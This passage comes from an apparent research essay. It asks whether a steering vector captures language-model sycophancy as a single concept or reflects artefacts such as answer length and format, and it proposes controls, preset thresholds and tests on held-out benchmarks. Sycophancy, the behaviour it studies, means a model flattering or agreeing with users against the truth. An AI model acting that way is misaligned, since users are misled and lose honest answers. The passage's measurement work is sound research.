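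| Controls | All much weaker | Label-only vectors nearly as strong | Label-only vectors weak on balanced data | Several dissimilar vectors as strong as the original |
| Removal from the unsteered model | Less sycophancy everywhere | Little change once artefacts are balanced | Less sycophancy everywhere after removing the shared heads' component | Little change, because other directions remain |

Results would probably be mixed, so researchers should set thresholds in advance. They might require a vector to beat 95% of random vectors on every held-out benchmark and to have at least half the effect of the vector computed from that benchmark. These thresholds are partly arbitrary, but choosing them after seeing the results would let almost any vector pass.

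If two dissimilar vectors passed every test, the experiment would not show which was the model's own direction for sycophancy. As the null-space argument implies, they might differ only in parts that do not affect the output. Either would still count as a concept-level vector in the practical sense that it changes sycophancy, and little else, in every setting researchers have tried.

### If the concept has no single direction

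All of this assumes that a model represents a concept with one direction, which may not be true. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between ordinary and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available methods, so a scheme with several directions could still be uniform if researchers knew where to look for each kind of belief.

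The sycophancy experiment could detect such a case because it varies format and the length rule independently. Suppose that vectors transfer well between benchmarks with opposite length rules when both are multiple-choice or both are conversations, but not from one format to the other. Length can't explain this pattern. The model would appear to have a separate direction for each format, and each vector should have a narrower name. If the vectors failed to transfer even between benchmarks in the same format, an artefact would be the more likely explanation.

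Researchers could then test whether a few directions are enough. They could compute two, say, from some of the benchmarks, add a rule for choosing between them based only on the prompt, and test them on benchmarks written later. Only the later benchmarks count, because adding directions will always improve the fit to the original ones. If two directions covered every new benchmark, sycophancy would have a compact representation that no single steering vector could capture. If each new benchmark required its own direction, "sycophancy" might be a useful name for a group of behaviours, but it would not name anything these methods could find in the model.
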